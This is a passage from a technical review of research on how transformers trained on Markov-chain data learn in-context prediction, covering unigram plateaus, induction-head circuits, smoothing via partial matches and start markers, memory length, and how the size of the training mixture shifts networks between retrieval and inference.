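Edelman and colleagues interpret the plateau as a *simplicity bias*, a tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. They suspect that the unigram solution delays learning of the better one. Their main evidence comes from training networks on a range of two-state mixtures. At one end of the range, the rows for A and B were nearly identical, so every chain was close to a biased coin and there was little to learn beyond symbol frequencies. At the other end, the two rows roughly mirrored each other, so A and B were about equally common in every chain and their frequencies carried little information. Networks trained on the mirrored chains learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original uniform mixture.

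However, the experiment changes the benefit of learning bigrams as well as the usefulness of unigrams. With exactly mirrored rows, knowing the transition probabilities rather than only the symbol frequencies improves prediction by an average of 0.28 bits per symbol. With independent uniform rows, the average improvement is only 0.12 bits. The networks that learned faster thus had more than twice as much to gain from the bigram solution, which could account for some of their speed.

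The second line of evidence is Edelman and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a minimal model. The model keeps two parts of the circuit: a weight for each distance the first layer can look back, and a table of weights for matching the current symbol with the symbols found there. It computes the unigram estimate if it looks back zero places and treats all pairs of symbols as matches. It computes the bigram estimate if it looks back one place and treats only identical symbols as matches.

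Starting with all the weights equal, they worked out the first two steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights to lower the loss. For two-state chains, the first step raises the matching weights for identical symbols about four times as much as those for different symbols, so the second layer starts to move towards the bigram solution. The first layer does not, because its largest increase is for distance zero and the increases get smaller with distance. Distance one overtakes distance zero only in the second step, once the matching table favours identical symbols. If the first step is small, it leaves the model with nearly equal matching weights and a preference for distance zero, which is roughly the unigram solution. With mirrored chains, the strong preference for distance zero disappears.

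This explains well why the two layers have to be learned in sequence, but it explains the long plateau less well. In simulations, the minimal model spent far less time near the unigram solution than the transformers did, if it stopped there at all. The proof that two steps are enough to reach the bigram solution covers only two-state chains, and for the second step it replaces the training data with mirrored chains that are close to fair coins.

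Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateau more directly. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and training hardly moves where it is close to zero. They prove that it is close to zero at the unigram solution, the bigram solution and the other incomplete solutions on the way to a longer context. At the bigram solution, for example, the model gives the correct probabilities for the next symbol given only the last one. The heads that could fetch earlier symbols are inactive, so small weight changes can alter the forecast only in ways that depend on the last symbol. The errors from ignoring earlier symbols then cancel out on average, and the gradient gives no direction for reducing them.

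The gradient reaches zero only as sequence length and weights go to infinity, and the proof is for a simplified transformer. The result explains why training slows down near these solutions, but not how training escapes them. It also doesn't depend on recency, since under some further assumptions the gradient can also approach zero at a solution that matches only the symbol two places back.

In a test by Varre and colleagues with five symbols and chains of order 2, both first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly. Both then attended to the previous symbol, and the network behaved like a bigram estimator for a long stretch. Finally, one head shifted its attention to the symbol two places back, and the network became a trigram estimator.

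### Learning which earlier position matters

In a Markov chain of order 1, each symbol depends only on the one before it. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies a more general task in which a hidden graph links each position to at most one earlier position, its parent. The graph is the same in every training sequence, but each sequence has its own transition probabilities. In one example, odd positions hold random inputs and each even position holds the output for the input just before it. The network has to learn the graph during training and estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt.

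Trained two-layer networks stored the graph in the first layer, where each position learned to attend to its parent. The second layer attended, as before, to positions whose parent held the same symbol as the final position. When every parent is the previous position, this mechanism is the statistical induction head.

Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution in a simplified network. The gradient for attending to the parent equals a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one symbol helps predict another. A more distant ancestor can affect a symbol only through its parent, so it is less informative. The attention weight for the parent therefore grows fastest and eventually dominates.

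Two-state chains with mirrored rows show how the strength of this signal depends on distance. Let λ be the probability of a repeat minus the probability of a switch, which is positive for chains that tend to repeat and negative for chains that tend to alternate. The correlation between two symbols d places apart is λ^d. If the first layer attends d places back, the second layer selects positions whose symbols have correlation λ^d with the current symbol. The next symbol has correlation λ with the current one, so these positions help the forecast if λ^d and λ have the same sign. The gradient for distance d is therefore proportional to the average of λ^{d+1} over the training chains, apart from a factor for sequence length.

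If λ is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1, that average is 1/3 at distance one, 0 at distance two, 1/5 at distance three and 0 at distance four. At even distances, alternating chains hurt the network's predictions as much as repeating chains help them. This explains why, shortly before the second drop in loss, the transformers trained by Edelman and colleagues began to attend more to symbols an odd number of places back, even though only the previous symbol matters in these chains.

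In both studies, the first layer can learn where to attend only once the second layer has begun to match identical symbols, although the studies seem to disagree about which layer comes first. In Edelman and colleagues' calculation, the second layer changes first. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer before the second, but the second layer of the simplified network in their proof starts with a small preference for identical symbols, and the gradient for the first layer is proportional to that preference.

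Nichani and colleagues proved that, with long enough sequences, the trained network's estimates also approach the true probabilities for chains unlike any in training, provided that no transition is too rare. This result concerns inference from plentiful data, where a prior has little influence. The network in the proof returns raw frequencies, so Nichani and colleagues had to add a small constant to every forecast to keep an unseen symbol from making the loss infinite. The proof also assumes that training covers a wide range of chains, and training on only a few chains can lead to a different solution.

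When a symbol had several parents, trained networks used one first-layer head for each. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen et al., 2024) proves that training converges to a generalised induction head for higher-order chains. According to Varre and colleagues, the proof applies to a network whose heads start at different positions and which is trained in three stages, which removes the plateaus. The relevant distance can also vary between sequences. Feder and Urbanke report that the transformers in *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) learned to infer from the prompt which earlier position mattered.

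### Training on a single chain

If all the training sequences come from the same chain, a network can store the transition probabilities in its weights and doesn't need to estimate them from the prompt. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues studied this case with binary chains in *Attention with Markov* (2024). One layer is enough, because the forecast depends only on the current symbol. In a one-layer network that had learned the chain, attention contributed only about 1 percent of the signal, so earlier symbols had almost no effect on the forecast. Some networks learned only the unigram forecast, even on this easy task.

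The outcome depended on p, the chain's probability of moving from 0 to 1, and q, its probability of moving from 1 to 0. If p + q is less than 1, a symbol is more likely after itself than after the other symbol. If p + q is greater than 1, the reverse is true. Makkuva and colleagues proved that in the second case, a one-layer network with *weight tying* has a bad local minimum at the unigram forecast. This is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, although better settings exist. Weight tying means that the network uses the same vectors to represent input symbols and to score possible next symbols.

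In the experiments, weight-tied networks always learned chains with p + q below 1 and often got stuck on the others. A likely reason is that some of the input passes straight through to the output, which with tied weights raises the score of the symbol that just occurred. This helps when the chain tends to repeat symbols and hurts when it tends to alternate.

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, for example, the symbol 1 makes up 38 percent of the sequence in the long run, and a stuck network gave it that probability at every position. Its loss was 0.96 bits per symbol, compared with a possible 0.89. It gave another 1 a probability of 0.38 after a 1, when the true probability is 0.2, and another 0 a probability of 0.62 after a 0, when the true probability is 0.5. The network therefore showed persistence bias after both symbols, although it had learned only how common each one is. On a chain that tends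 to repeat, the same kind of forecast would look like alternation bias. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, it would give another 0 a probability of 0.6 after a 0, when the true probability is 0.8.

This trap is specific to the architecture. When Makkuva and colleagues removed weight tying, so that the input and output had separate vectors, the one-layer networks learned all the chains. Networks with two or more layers paused at the unigram loss before reaching the optimum, with or without weight tying. The initial weights also matter, and *Local to Global* (2024) examines their effect on the same one-layer model.

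Chains of order 2 were harder to learn. Makkuva and colleagues interleaved two independent chains, so that the next symbol depended on the one before the current symbol. Networks of every depth settled on the unigram forecast when they could attend to the whole sequence. They learned the chain only when the researchers limited attention to a short window of recent symbols. One-layer networks succeeded with a window of 40 symbols and failed with 100, and deeper networks needed an even shorter window.

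It isn't clear why these networks failed when Edelman and colleagues' networks learned chains of order 2 with access to up to 200 symbols. One difference is that the current symbol in the interleaved sequences doesn't help predict the next one, so a network gains nothing by learning bigrams first. Edelman and colleagues' networks did go through a bigram phase, but they learned faster on mirrored chains, which suggests that an intermediate solution can also slow learning. The two experiments also differ in whether the chain changes between sequences, so comparing them doesn't settle the question.

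### A bias during training and a prior in the finished model

During the plateau, a network forecasts as if successive symbols were independent. When the rows for A and B are drawn independently and uniformly, they are practically never identical, so the training mixture contains essentially no processes with independent symbols. A Bayesian forecaster with this mixture as its prior would use bigrams from the start. The unigram phase is therefore a stage of training, and it ends when a network that can represent the better solution is trained for long enough.

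A trained transformer can also predict from symbol frequencies alone if the order of symbols carried no information in its training data. Feder and Urbanke trained two four-layer transformers on a mixture of 64-symbol sources, some with independent symbols and others with Markov dependence of varying strength. One network saw the sequences in their original order. For the other, they shuffled all the symbols after the first, which kept the frequencies but destroyed the dependence. At each of the 16 positions compared, the second network's loss was within 0.0043 bits of the loss of a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies.

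Feder and Urbanke then tested both networks on sequences in their original order. When the symbols were independent, the network trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse than the other, because it allowed for dependence that wasn't there. When the dependence was fairly strong, it did better by 0.263 bits per symbol after 64 symbols, and the corresponding Bayesian calculation gives 0.262. Both differences follow from the prior over sources. If they came from an interrupted training run instead, we would have no reason to expect such a close match with the Bayesian calculation.

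Longer prompts can help to tell the two apart. Suppose a forecaster initially gives equal weight to a coin of unknown bias and a two-state Markov chain with a uniform prior on each row. After BBBAABABABA, the chain's posterior weight is 0.57 and the forecast for B is 0.61, between the unigram and bigram estimates. A prompt of 87 symbols also starts with B and ends with A, and in it B follows A 30 times out of 40 and A follows B 31 times out of 46. After this prompt, the chain's weight is above 0.99 and the forecast for B is 0.74. A network stuck at the unigram solution would still give B a probability of about 0.53, and more symbols in the same proportions would not change that.

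## Smoothing and memory length in the attention circuit

Counting exact matches becomes less reliable as the context gets longer. In the string BBBAABABABA from the previous section, matching the final A gives B a probability of 3/4. Matching the last three symbols, ABA, gives B a probability of 1, because B followed both earlier occurrences. A then gets a probability of zero, and the loss would be infinite if A came next. The last six symbols, BABABA, have not occurred before, so counting gives no forecast.

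With V symbols, a chain of order k has V^k contexts. Five symbols and order 2 give 25 contexts, and a prompt of 32 symbols contains each of them about once on average. Order 4 gives 625 contexts, most of which can't appear in a prompt that short. Earlier language models called n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, had the same problem. Their designers dealt with it by *smoothing* the counts, and the best way to smooth depends on the prior.

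### How a prior becomes a smoothing rule

Call the list of next-symbol probabilities after one context a row. If every row comes independently from a Dirichlet distribution that treats all symbols alike, with parameter α, the best forecast for symbol m after context u is

$$\frac{N_u(m)+\alpha}{N_u+\alpha V},$$

where N_u is the number of times something has followed u, and N_u(m) is the number of times it was m. This is *add-α smoothing*. The prior acts like α imaginary occurrences of each symbol after each context. The uniform prior from the previous section has α = 1, and it lowers the forecast for B after ABA from 1 to 3/4.

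Independent rows are a strong assumption. In English, the words that follow "in the" have much in common with the words that follow "the". A *hierarchical Dirichlet prior* builds in this kind of similarity. It first draws a base distribution, then a row for each single symbol that resembles the base, and then a row for each pair that resembles the row for the pair's more recent symbol. For an observer who already knew the row for A, written π_A, the best forecast after BA would be

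$$\frac{N_{BA}(m)+\eta\,\pi_A(m)}{N_{BA}+\eta},$$

where η measures how closely rows follow their parents. If η is 5, the shorter context counts for as much as five observations of the longer one. A real forecaster has to estimate A's row from the same prompt, and the exact Bayesian forecast then has no simple formula.

### Partial matches and pseudo-counts

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, Francesco D'Angelo, Oğuz Kaan Yüksel and colleagues show how two attention layers can smooth. As in the basic circuit, the first layer gives each position a copy of the k symbols before it. The second layer compares these with the last k symbols of the prompt and adds β_r to the position's score if they agree at place r, where r = 1 is the most recent symbol. Attention exponentiates the scores, so each agreement multiplies the position's weight by a fixed factor. The forecast is

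$$P(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/V+\sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}.$$

Here M ranges over the possible sets of places that agree, and β_M is the sum of β_r over r in M. N_M is the number of positions that agree at exactly the places in M, and N_M(m) is the number of those positions that hold m. The terms with κ come from a marker at the start of the sequence and disappear if there is no marker.

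In the example with k = 1, ten positions have a predecessor. The four that follow an A hold three Bs and one A, and the other six hold two Bs and four As. If β is very large, only the four matching positions count, and B gets 3/4. If a match weighs three times as much as a non-match, B gets (3×3 + 2)/(3×4 + 6) = 11/18, or about 0.61.

The start marker, a token that many transformers place before every sequence, provides another way to smooth. In this circuit its vector represents all symbols equally, so attending to it adds the same amount to each symbol's forecast. If β is very large and the marker has twice the weight of an exact match, the effect is the same as counting one extra A and one extra B. The forecast for B is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3, as in add-one smoothing. More generally, a marker with αV times the weight of an exact match gives add-α smoothing.

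The marker pulls the forecast towards equal probabilities, while partial matches pull it towards frequencies in the prompt. As exact matches accumulate, the marker's share of attention falls, as a prior's influence should. But non-matching positions accumulate about as fast as matching ones, so with a fixed β their influence never fades. Without a marker, attention can imitate add-α smoothing only if the weight of an exact match grows with the length of the prompt. For chains of order 1 and a prompt of T symbols, an approximation by D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues sets this weight at 1 + (T − 2)/(αV). With α = 1, the weight is 5.5 for the 11-symbol example, which gives B a probability of 0.66, and 500 for a 1,000-symbol prompt.

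### Comparison with classical smoothing

*Jelinek–Mercer interpolation* takes a weighted average of the raw estimates from contexts of every length up to k, with the same weights for every prompt. *Katz back-off*, in the simplified form that D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues describe, uses only the longest context that has occurred before.

Partial matching also averages over context lengths. In the order-1 example, tripling the weight of a match is equivalent to averaging the frequency of B over all ten positions (1/2) with the bigram estimate (3/4), using weights of 10/18 and 8/18. These weights depend on the counts in the prompt. Full matches dominate when there are many of them. When there are none, shorter matches determine the prediction, much as in back-off, without a separate rule. Partial matching also uses matches with gaps, such as a position that agrees on the second-to-last symbol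 but not the last.

The methods give these probabilities for B after BBBAABABABA:

| Method | Context BA (3 earlier occurrences) | Context BABABA (none) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | 0.67 | undefined |
| Add-one smoothing | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Jelinek–Mercer, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Katz back-off | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Partial matching, factor of 3 per agreement | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The 0.83 excludes the full context, which has no estimate, and the 1.00 is based on a single earlier occurrence of ABABA. The 0.50 is the right forecast if the 64 rows of a binary order-6 chain are independent, because the rest of the prompt then gives no information about the unseen row, but it ignores useful evidence if similar contexts have similar rows.

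### Networks trained under the two priors

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues tested the theory on order-2 chains with five symbols. They trained some networks on independent uniform rows and others on a hierarchical prior with η = 5. They compared a hand-built version of the circuit with a simplified attention-only transformer and a standard two-layer transformer by measuring the KL divergence between the true row and the forecast.

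Under the independent prior, the hand-built circuit did badly on short sequences when it counted only exact matches. It came close to the Bayesian optimum when it also used partial matches, with a weight adapted to the sequence length, or when it used exact matches and a start marker. Trained networks also came close with or without the marker, and their attention followed the same patterns as the circuit's. They spread attention over exact and partial matches when there was no marker, and attended to exact matches and the marker when there was one.

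Under the hierarchical prior, trained networks gave weight to partial matches even when they had a marker. They clearly outperformed add-α smoothing at every value of α tested. A hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers, β₁ and β₂, did as well as the fully trained networks.

Training made β₁ larger than β₂, so an earlier context that shared only the most recent symbol with the current context counted for more than one that shared only the older symbol. This fits the hierarchical prior, in which pairs with the same recent symbol have rows that resemble a common parent. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues leave open whether the learned weights are optimal under either prior.

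For the hierarchical prior, the researchers compared the networks only with count-based methods, so the networks' distance from the Bayesian optimum is unknown. They also trained a separate network for each of nine sequence lengths, so each network's smoothing had to suit only one length. Some of the agreement with the hand-built circuit came from the setup rather than from training. The researchers fixed the marker's vector at its neutral value, and in the simplified network without a marker, the first layer began training with the copying pattern already in place.

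Feder and Urbanke compare networks with the exact Bayesian forecast, using a different family of linked rows. In their linked family, all 64 rows of a sequence are distorted versions of one base distribution, which changes from sequence to sequence. In their unlinked family, the rows share no such unknown base. They looked at forecasts made when the current symbol had just appeared for the first time, so the prompt contained no exact match.

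Transformers trained on the linked family drew on other contexts. With mild distortion, their forecasts after 64 symbols were about 0.79 bits better than a uniform forecast. The eight-layer networks were within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian forecast in every setting tested. With strong distortion, the transformer's forecast was 0.01 bits worse than the Bayesian one, compared with 0.21 bits for a forecast from symbol frequencies alone. Transformers trained on the unlinked family made almost uniform forecasts for new symbols, which is correct for that family.

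These results are good evidence that the smoothing comes from the training mixture, since the networks used information from other contexts only when doing so helped in training. Smoothing doesn't require attention. According to Feder and Urbanke, *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) shows that a single layer of Mamba can implement add-one smoothing. Mamba is an architecture that keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of attending to earlier positions.

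### A prior over memory length

So far, the forecaster has known the order of the chain, which is the number of previous symbols that the next one depends on. If it doesn't know the order, it also needs a prior over it. For example, it might consider orders 0 to 3, with independent uniform priors on the rows of each order's transition table, and treat the opening symbols as equally likely to be A or B. With equal prior weights on the four orders, the posterior weights after BBBAABABABA are 0.10, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.50, and the forecast for B is 0.68. The higher orders get more weight because the string ends in a regular alternation. If the prior weight instead halves with each extra symbol of memory, the posterior weights are 0.35, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.21, and the forecast falls to 0.63.

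The number of past symbols needed for a forecast can also vary within a sequence. For example, the last symbol might be enough if it is an A, but the forecast might depend on the last three symbols if it is a B. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) represents such a process as a tree of contexts with a maximum depth. Context-tree weighting averages over all possible trees, so it includes a prior over memory length. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2026) study transformers on this problem in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning…*. Feder and Urbanke report that they built a transformer that carries out context-tree weighting exactly, and that trained transformers with two or more layers can learn the task.

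*Selective Induction Heads*, by D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, studies a simpler case in which each symbol depends on just one earlier symbol. The distance to that symbol is the *lag*. All training sequences share one transition rule, which the network can store in its weights. Each sequence's lag is drawn with equal probability from a short list, such as 1, 2 and 3, so the network has to infer from the prompt which lag applies.

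For example, suppose that the lag is 1 or 2, and that each symbol repeats the one at that lag with probability 0.8. In the prompt BBBAABAB, starting from the third symbol, two symbols fit only lag 2 and one fits only lag 1. The others fit both lags or neither. Lag 2 is therefore four times as likely as lag 1. The probability that A comes next is 0.8 under lag 2 and 0.2 under lag 1, so the Bayesian average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

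The circuit for this task has three layers. The first scores how well each lag explains each symbol, and the second collects the scores. The third averages the scores for each lag and attends to the symbol at the lag with the highest average. The output layer applies the stored transition rule to that symbol. Trained three-layer networks had attention patterns similar to the circuit's. Two-layer networks failed with every combination of heads that the researchers tried, and using more than three layers brought no improvement.

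In the trained networks, the last layer's attention put almost all its weight on a single lag. In the example, such a network would give A a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.68. The difference disappears in long prompts, because the posterior also concentrates on one lag. When the training list had only two lags, trained networks were closer to the Bayesian average on short prompts. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion prove that the averaged scores favour the right lag in some special cases, including two lags, and support the general claim with simulations.

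The constructed circuit's weights fix the list of lags it can use. A circuit built for lags 1 to 3 gives lag 4 a prior probability of zero, and no evidence in the prompt could change that. But the circuit needs much less data than a general order-3 estimator, because it only has to choose among three lags, while the estimator has to learn 125 rows from the prompt when there are five symbols.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) allows several lags to matter at once, with unknown weights, so the relevant prior is over ways of dividing influence among lags. The paper describes a three-layer transformer that performs one step of mirror descent, an iterative method that can estimate such weights, and proves that this step gives a first-order approximation to the Bayesian forecast. Trained transformers closely matched the construction in their forecasts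 and attention patterns, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

### How many layers and heads long memory needs

In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) found that, after long training, two-layer networks with one head per layer learned Markov chains of order 4. Three-layer networks learned chains of order 8, the highest order they tried. Edelman and colleagues' single-head networks had learned only bigrams, which had suggested that a two-layer network needs k first-layer heads to learn a chain of order k.

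A single attention head can encode the last k symbols in one vector by attending to them with weights that grow with distance, for example by a factor of 3 per step. In the context ABA, the most recent A gets a weight of 1, the B gets 3 and the older A gets 9, for totals of 10 for A and 3 for B. Every context of that length has different totals, so the vector identifies the context.

Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products, so a different context can score higher than an identical one. ABA, with totals of 10 and 3, scores 10² + 3² = 109 against itself, but AAA, with totals of 13 and 0, scores 130 against it. Layer normalisation, a standard transformer component, can solve this by rescaling all the vectors to the same length, so that an identical context always scores highest.

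Using this method, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that three layers with one head each can compute the raw estimate for a chain of any order. The first two layers encode two contexts, one that ends with the current symbol and one that ends just before it, and the third finds matches. In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, Chanakya Ekbote and colleagues reduced this to two layers by having the feed-forward layer between them compute one encoding from the other. A single layer is not enough for order 3 unless its number of heads or vector size grows almost in proportion to the prompt length.

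The normalisation and feed-forward layers matter here. Rajaraman and colleagues also studied attention-only networks in which attention before the last layer depends only on position. A two-layer network of this kind needs at least k − 2 first-layer heads to find exact matches of k symbols. With one head per layer, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of k. The position-only assumption fits their trained order-1 networks well, but at higher orders attention depended somewhat on the symbols.

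The single-vector code also affects smoothing. After rescaling, ABA has a similarity of 0.99 to ABB but only 0.37 to BBA. Unless attention is very sharp, the circuit will therefore mix in contexts that share the older symbols, even if the most recent one differs. Networks trained under the hierarchical prior learned the opposite. Ekbote and colleagues did train an order-3 network that attended most to the oldest of the last three symbols, but its training rows were independent, so partial matches were uninformative. The code also needs more numerical precision as k grows, because the most recent symbol makes up a smaller part of the total.

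Most of these results concern what a network can represent. Ekbote and colleagues also prove that gradient descent finds the circuit, but only for order 1 and in a simplified network. Still, the results make it less likely that depth alone explains why a transformer's prior favors short memory. The training mixture and the difficulty of learning longer dependence are more plausible causes.

A network that can use long memory may also use it when a shorter memory would predict better. If all its training sequences came from binary order-8 chains, with each context's next-symbol probability drawn independently from a uniform distribution, its prior would treat the 256 contexts as unrelated. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, it would have seen each context only about four times, so its forecasts would still be noisy, even though the overall fraction of heads would give a good estimate of the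 coin's bias.

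## How the training mixture sets the prior

Most of the networks in the last two sections were trained on a new chain for every sequence, and a few were trained on a single chain. Between these extremes, researchers can fix a set of chains, draw each training sequence from one of them, and vary the size of the set. Varying the size changes only the training mixture, so it directly tests how the mixture affects the prior.

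In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. Each chain had ten states, and the rows of its transition matrix came from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. The networks received newly sampled sequences of 512 symbols throughout training, so they could memorise the chains but not the sequences.

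### Retrieval and inference

Park and colleagues describe the networks' forecasts with four algorithms, which combine either retrieval or inference with either unigram or bigram statistics. *Retrieval* works out which training chains probably produced the prompt and forecasts from their stored transition probabilities. *Inference* estimates the probabilities from the prompt alone.

In retrieval, the probability that symbol j comes next is proportional to

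$$\sum_n p_n\,\mathcal{L}(T_n \mid x_{1:t})\,T_n[x_t, j],$$

where T_n is the transition matrix of the nth training chain and p_n is that chain's frequency in training. The two versions differ in the likelihood 𝓛, which measures how well a chain fits the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unigram}} = \prod_i \pi_n[x_i], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bigram}} = \prod_i T_n[x_{i-1}, x_i].$$

π_n gives the long-run symbol frequencies in chain n. Bigram retrieval is Bayes' rule with the training set as the prior, except in how it treats the first symbol. Bigram inference is the add-one rule, which is Bayes' rule with the whole Dirichlet distribution as the prior.

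Suppose the training set has only two chains, equally common, with states A and B. One repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After BBBAABABABA, the four algorithms give B these probabilities:

| | Unigram statistics | Bigram statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Inference | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Unigram retrieval cannot distinguish the chains because A and B are equally common in both. Under bigram retrieval, the string's seven switches and three repeats favour the alternating chain by 9⁴ (6,561) to 1.

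Park and colleagues used two tests to identify a network's algorithm. In the first, they shuffled the symbols in the prompt, which leaves only the unigram statistics intact. If the forecasts got much worse, the network had been using bigrams. In the second, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and compared its forecasts with the training chains and with an equal number of fresh random chains. Forecasts that were closer to the training chains indicated retrieval.

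A weighted average of the four algorithms, fitted to each network's forecasts, matched them almost perfectly. Weights fitted only on training chains also predicted how the error on new chains rose and fell during training, although the networks did slightly better on new chains than the weights predicted.

Retrieval needs much less data than inference when the prompt comes from a training chain. With ten-state chains drawn this way, each symbol gives on average about 1.3 bits of evidence for the right chain over a wrong one. Choosing among 64 equally common chains takes 6 bits, so a dozen symbols are usually enough. Inference must estimate 90 free probabilities, and after 400 symbols its loss is still about 0.1 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that uses the chain's true probabilities.

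On a new chain, retrieval can predict worse than giving all ten symbols equal probability. Predicting from a random stored chain gives a loss about 1.3 bits per symbol higher than predicting from the true chain, while equal probabilities give a loss only about 0.54 bits higher. Park and colleagues found that, with many states, even the closest training chain predicts a new chain less well than the average of all the training chains. A longer prompt therefore makes retrieval worse on new chains, because it concentrates the weight on a single stored chain.

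### How many chains it takes

After 839 training steps, Park and colleagues' networks forecast new chains badly if they had trained on only a few chains. Their error on new chains fell slowly as the training set grew to 64 chains, then dropped abruptly. Beyond 64, their error was almost the same on new chains as on training chains.

Allan Raventós and colleagues found a similar threshold in 2023 for linear regression, where the network must infer a linear rule from example pairs. According to the summary in *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), networks trained on few rules behaved as if choosing among those rules. Networks trained on more than a critical number of rules approached ridge regression, the optimal method for the full distribution of rules.

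The arrangement of the training data also affects how much a transformer learns from its prompt. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label images and made some training sequences *bursty*, meaning that a class appeared several times within one sequence. Burstier data produced more in-context learning and less reliance on labels stored in the weights. Many rare classes had a similar effect. Both properties make looking back at the prompt more useful and reduce the benefit of memorising.

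The new chains in Park and colleagues' main test come from the same Dirichlet distribution as the training chains, so they are only mildly new. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this case from distribution shift, in which the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks, and bounds the extra error when the two distributions are close. A network that passes Park and colleagues' test has therefore learned the distribution behind its training chains, which is a broader prior than the set of training chains but still a specific one.

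They also tried a sequence far outside that distribution, the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. A random row gives a particular symbol a probability above 0.95 only about twice in a trillion draws, and this pattern requires three such rows. A network in its bigram inference phase still continued the pattern with 100 percent accuracy. After 40 zeros, each followed by a 1, the add-one rule gives the symbol 1 a probability of 0.82, which is lower than the true probability but far higher than that of any other symbol. Later in training, after retrieval had taken over, the network used the closest training chain to continue the pattern, and accuracy fell to one third.

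The threshold of 64 chains is specific to this network and amount of training. With vectors four times as wide and the same estimated computation, inference appeared only when the training set had 1,024 chains or more. Switching to learned position vectors raised the threshold from 64 to 256. With two-state chains, retrieval still dominated even at 2,048 chains.

The two-state result gives little cause for concern, because a two-state chain has only two free probabilities and 2,048 random chains cover the possibilities densely. A new chain typically lies about 0.01 from the nearest stored one, while a prompt of 400 symbols determines each probability only to within about 0.035. Retrieval and inference therefore give nearly the same forecasts. A finite training set distorts forecasts mainly when it leaves large gaps between chains.

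### Why inference can be temporary

With 128 training chains, Park and colleagues' networks learned bigram inference after about 600 steps, and their errors fell on both training and new chains. The error on training chains then kept falling, but the error on new chains rose again as the networks returned to retrieval. By then, the researchers could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from individual units in the feed-forward layer, which they could not do during the inference phase. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the same *transience* in classification, where networks first learn from the context and gradually switch to memorised answers.

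Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in almost the same task. The first, at about 94 chains, depends on which of two circuits becomes useful first, because that circuit gets more weight in the forecast, which slows the other's learning. One circuit is the statistical induction head, which takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains. The other retrieves stored chains and takes longer to learn when there are more of them.

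They tested this explanation by changing the speed of each circuit. Slowing the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was observing, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold tenfold.

Close to the threshold, networks trained on the same 94 chains from different starting weights learned different priors. Some formed an induction head early, and others had still not formed one after 50,000 steps.

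In the retrieval circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols. The second attention layer averages these encodings over the whole prompt into a *task vector* that identifies the chain. The last feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next one. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from one chain's sequence with the task vector from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the second chain.

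The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to be a limit on how many chains this circuit can store and use. Between the two thresholds, inference appears first and retrieval eventually replaces it. Above the second, inference should last. However, 7,000 is an extrapolation from how quickly the inference phase lengthens as chains are added. A separate estimate, from the share of chains the networks memorised, gives about 5,000.

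Wurgaft and colleagues explain transience as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A memorising predictor, which assumes that the process is one of the D in the training set, has the lower training loss but has to store all of them. A generalising predictor, which assumes only the distribution they came from, is simpler. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

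$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss. ΔK^β stands for the difference between the two predictors' complexity penalties, and β sets how complexity translates into a penalty. The researchers estimated complexity from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The constants α and γ determine how quickly evidence from training accumulates. The network's forecast is an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted according to these odds.

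Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it. The crossover comes at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding processes to the training mixture increases the complexity penalty for memorising them. It also reduces the loss advantage of memorising, because a dense training set resembles the distribution it came from. If the penalty doubles, the advantage halves and α is 0.5, the crossover from generalising to memorising comes 16 times later. If the advantage almost disappears, the network may keep generalising no matter how long training lasts.

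The account also predicts that networks drift towards memorisation ever more slowly, and that behaviour changes sharply near the crossover. Both predictions held for the urns. The time to the crossover grew superlinearly with the number of urns, as predicted, although the last two crossovers measured deviated from the formula. With α, β and γ fitted to part of the data, the formula also matched the networks' forecasts across many combinations of training length and number of tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

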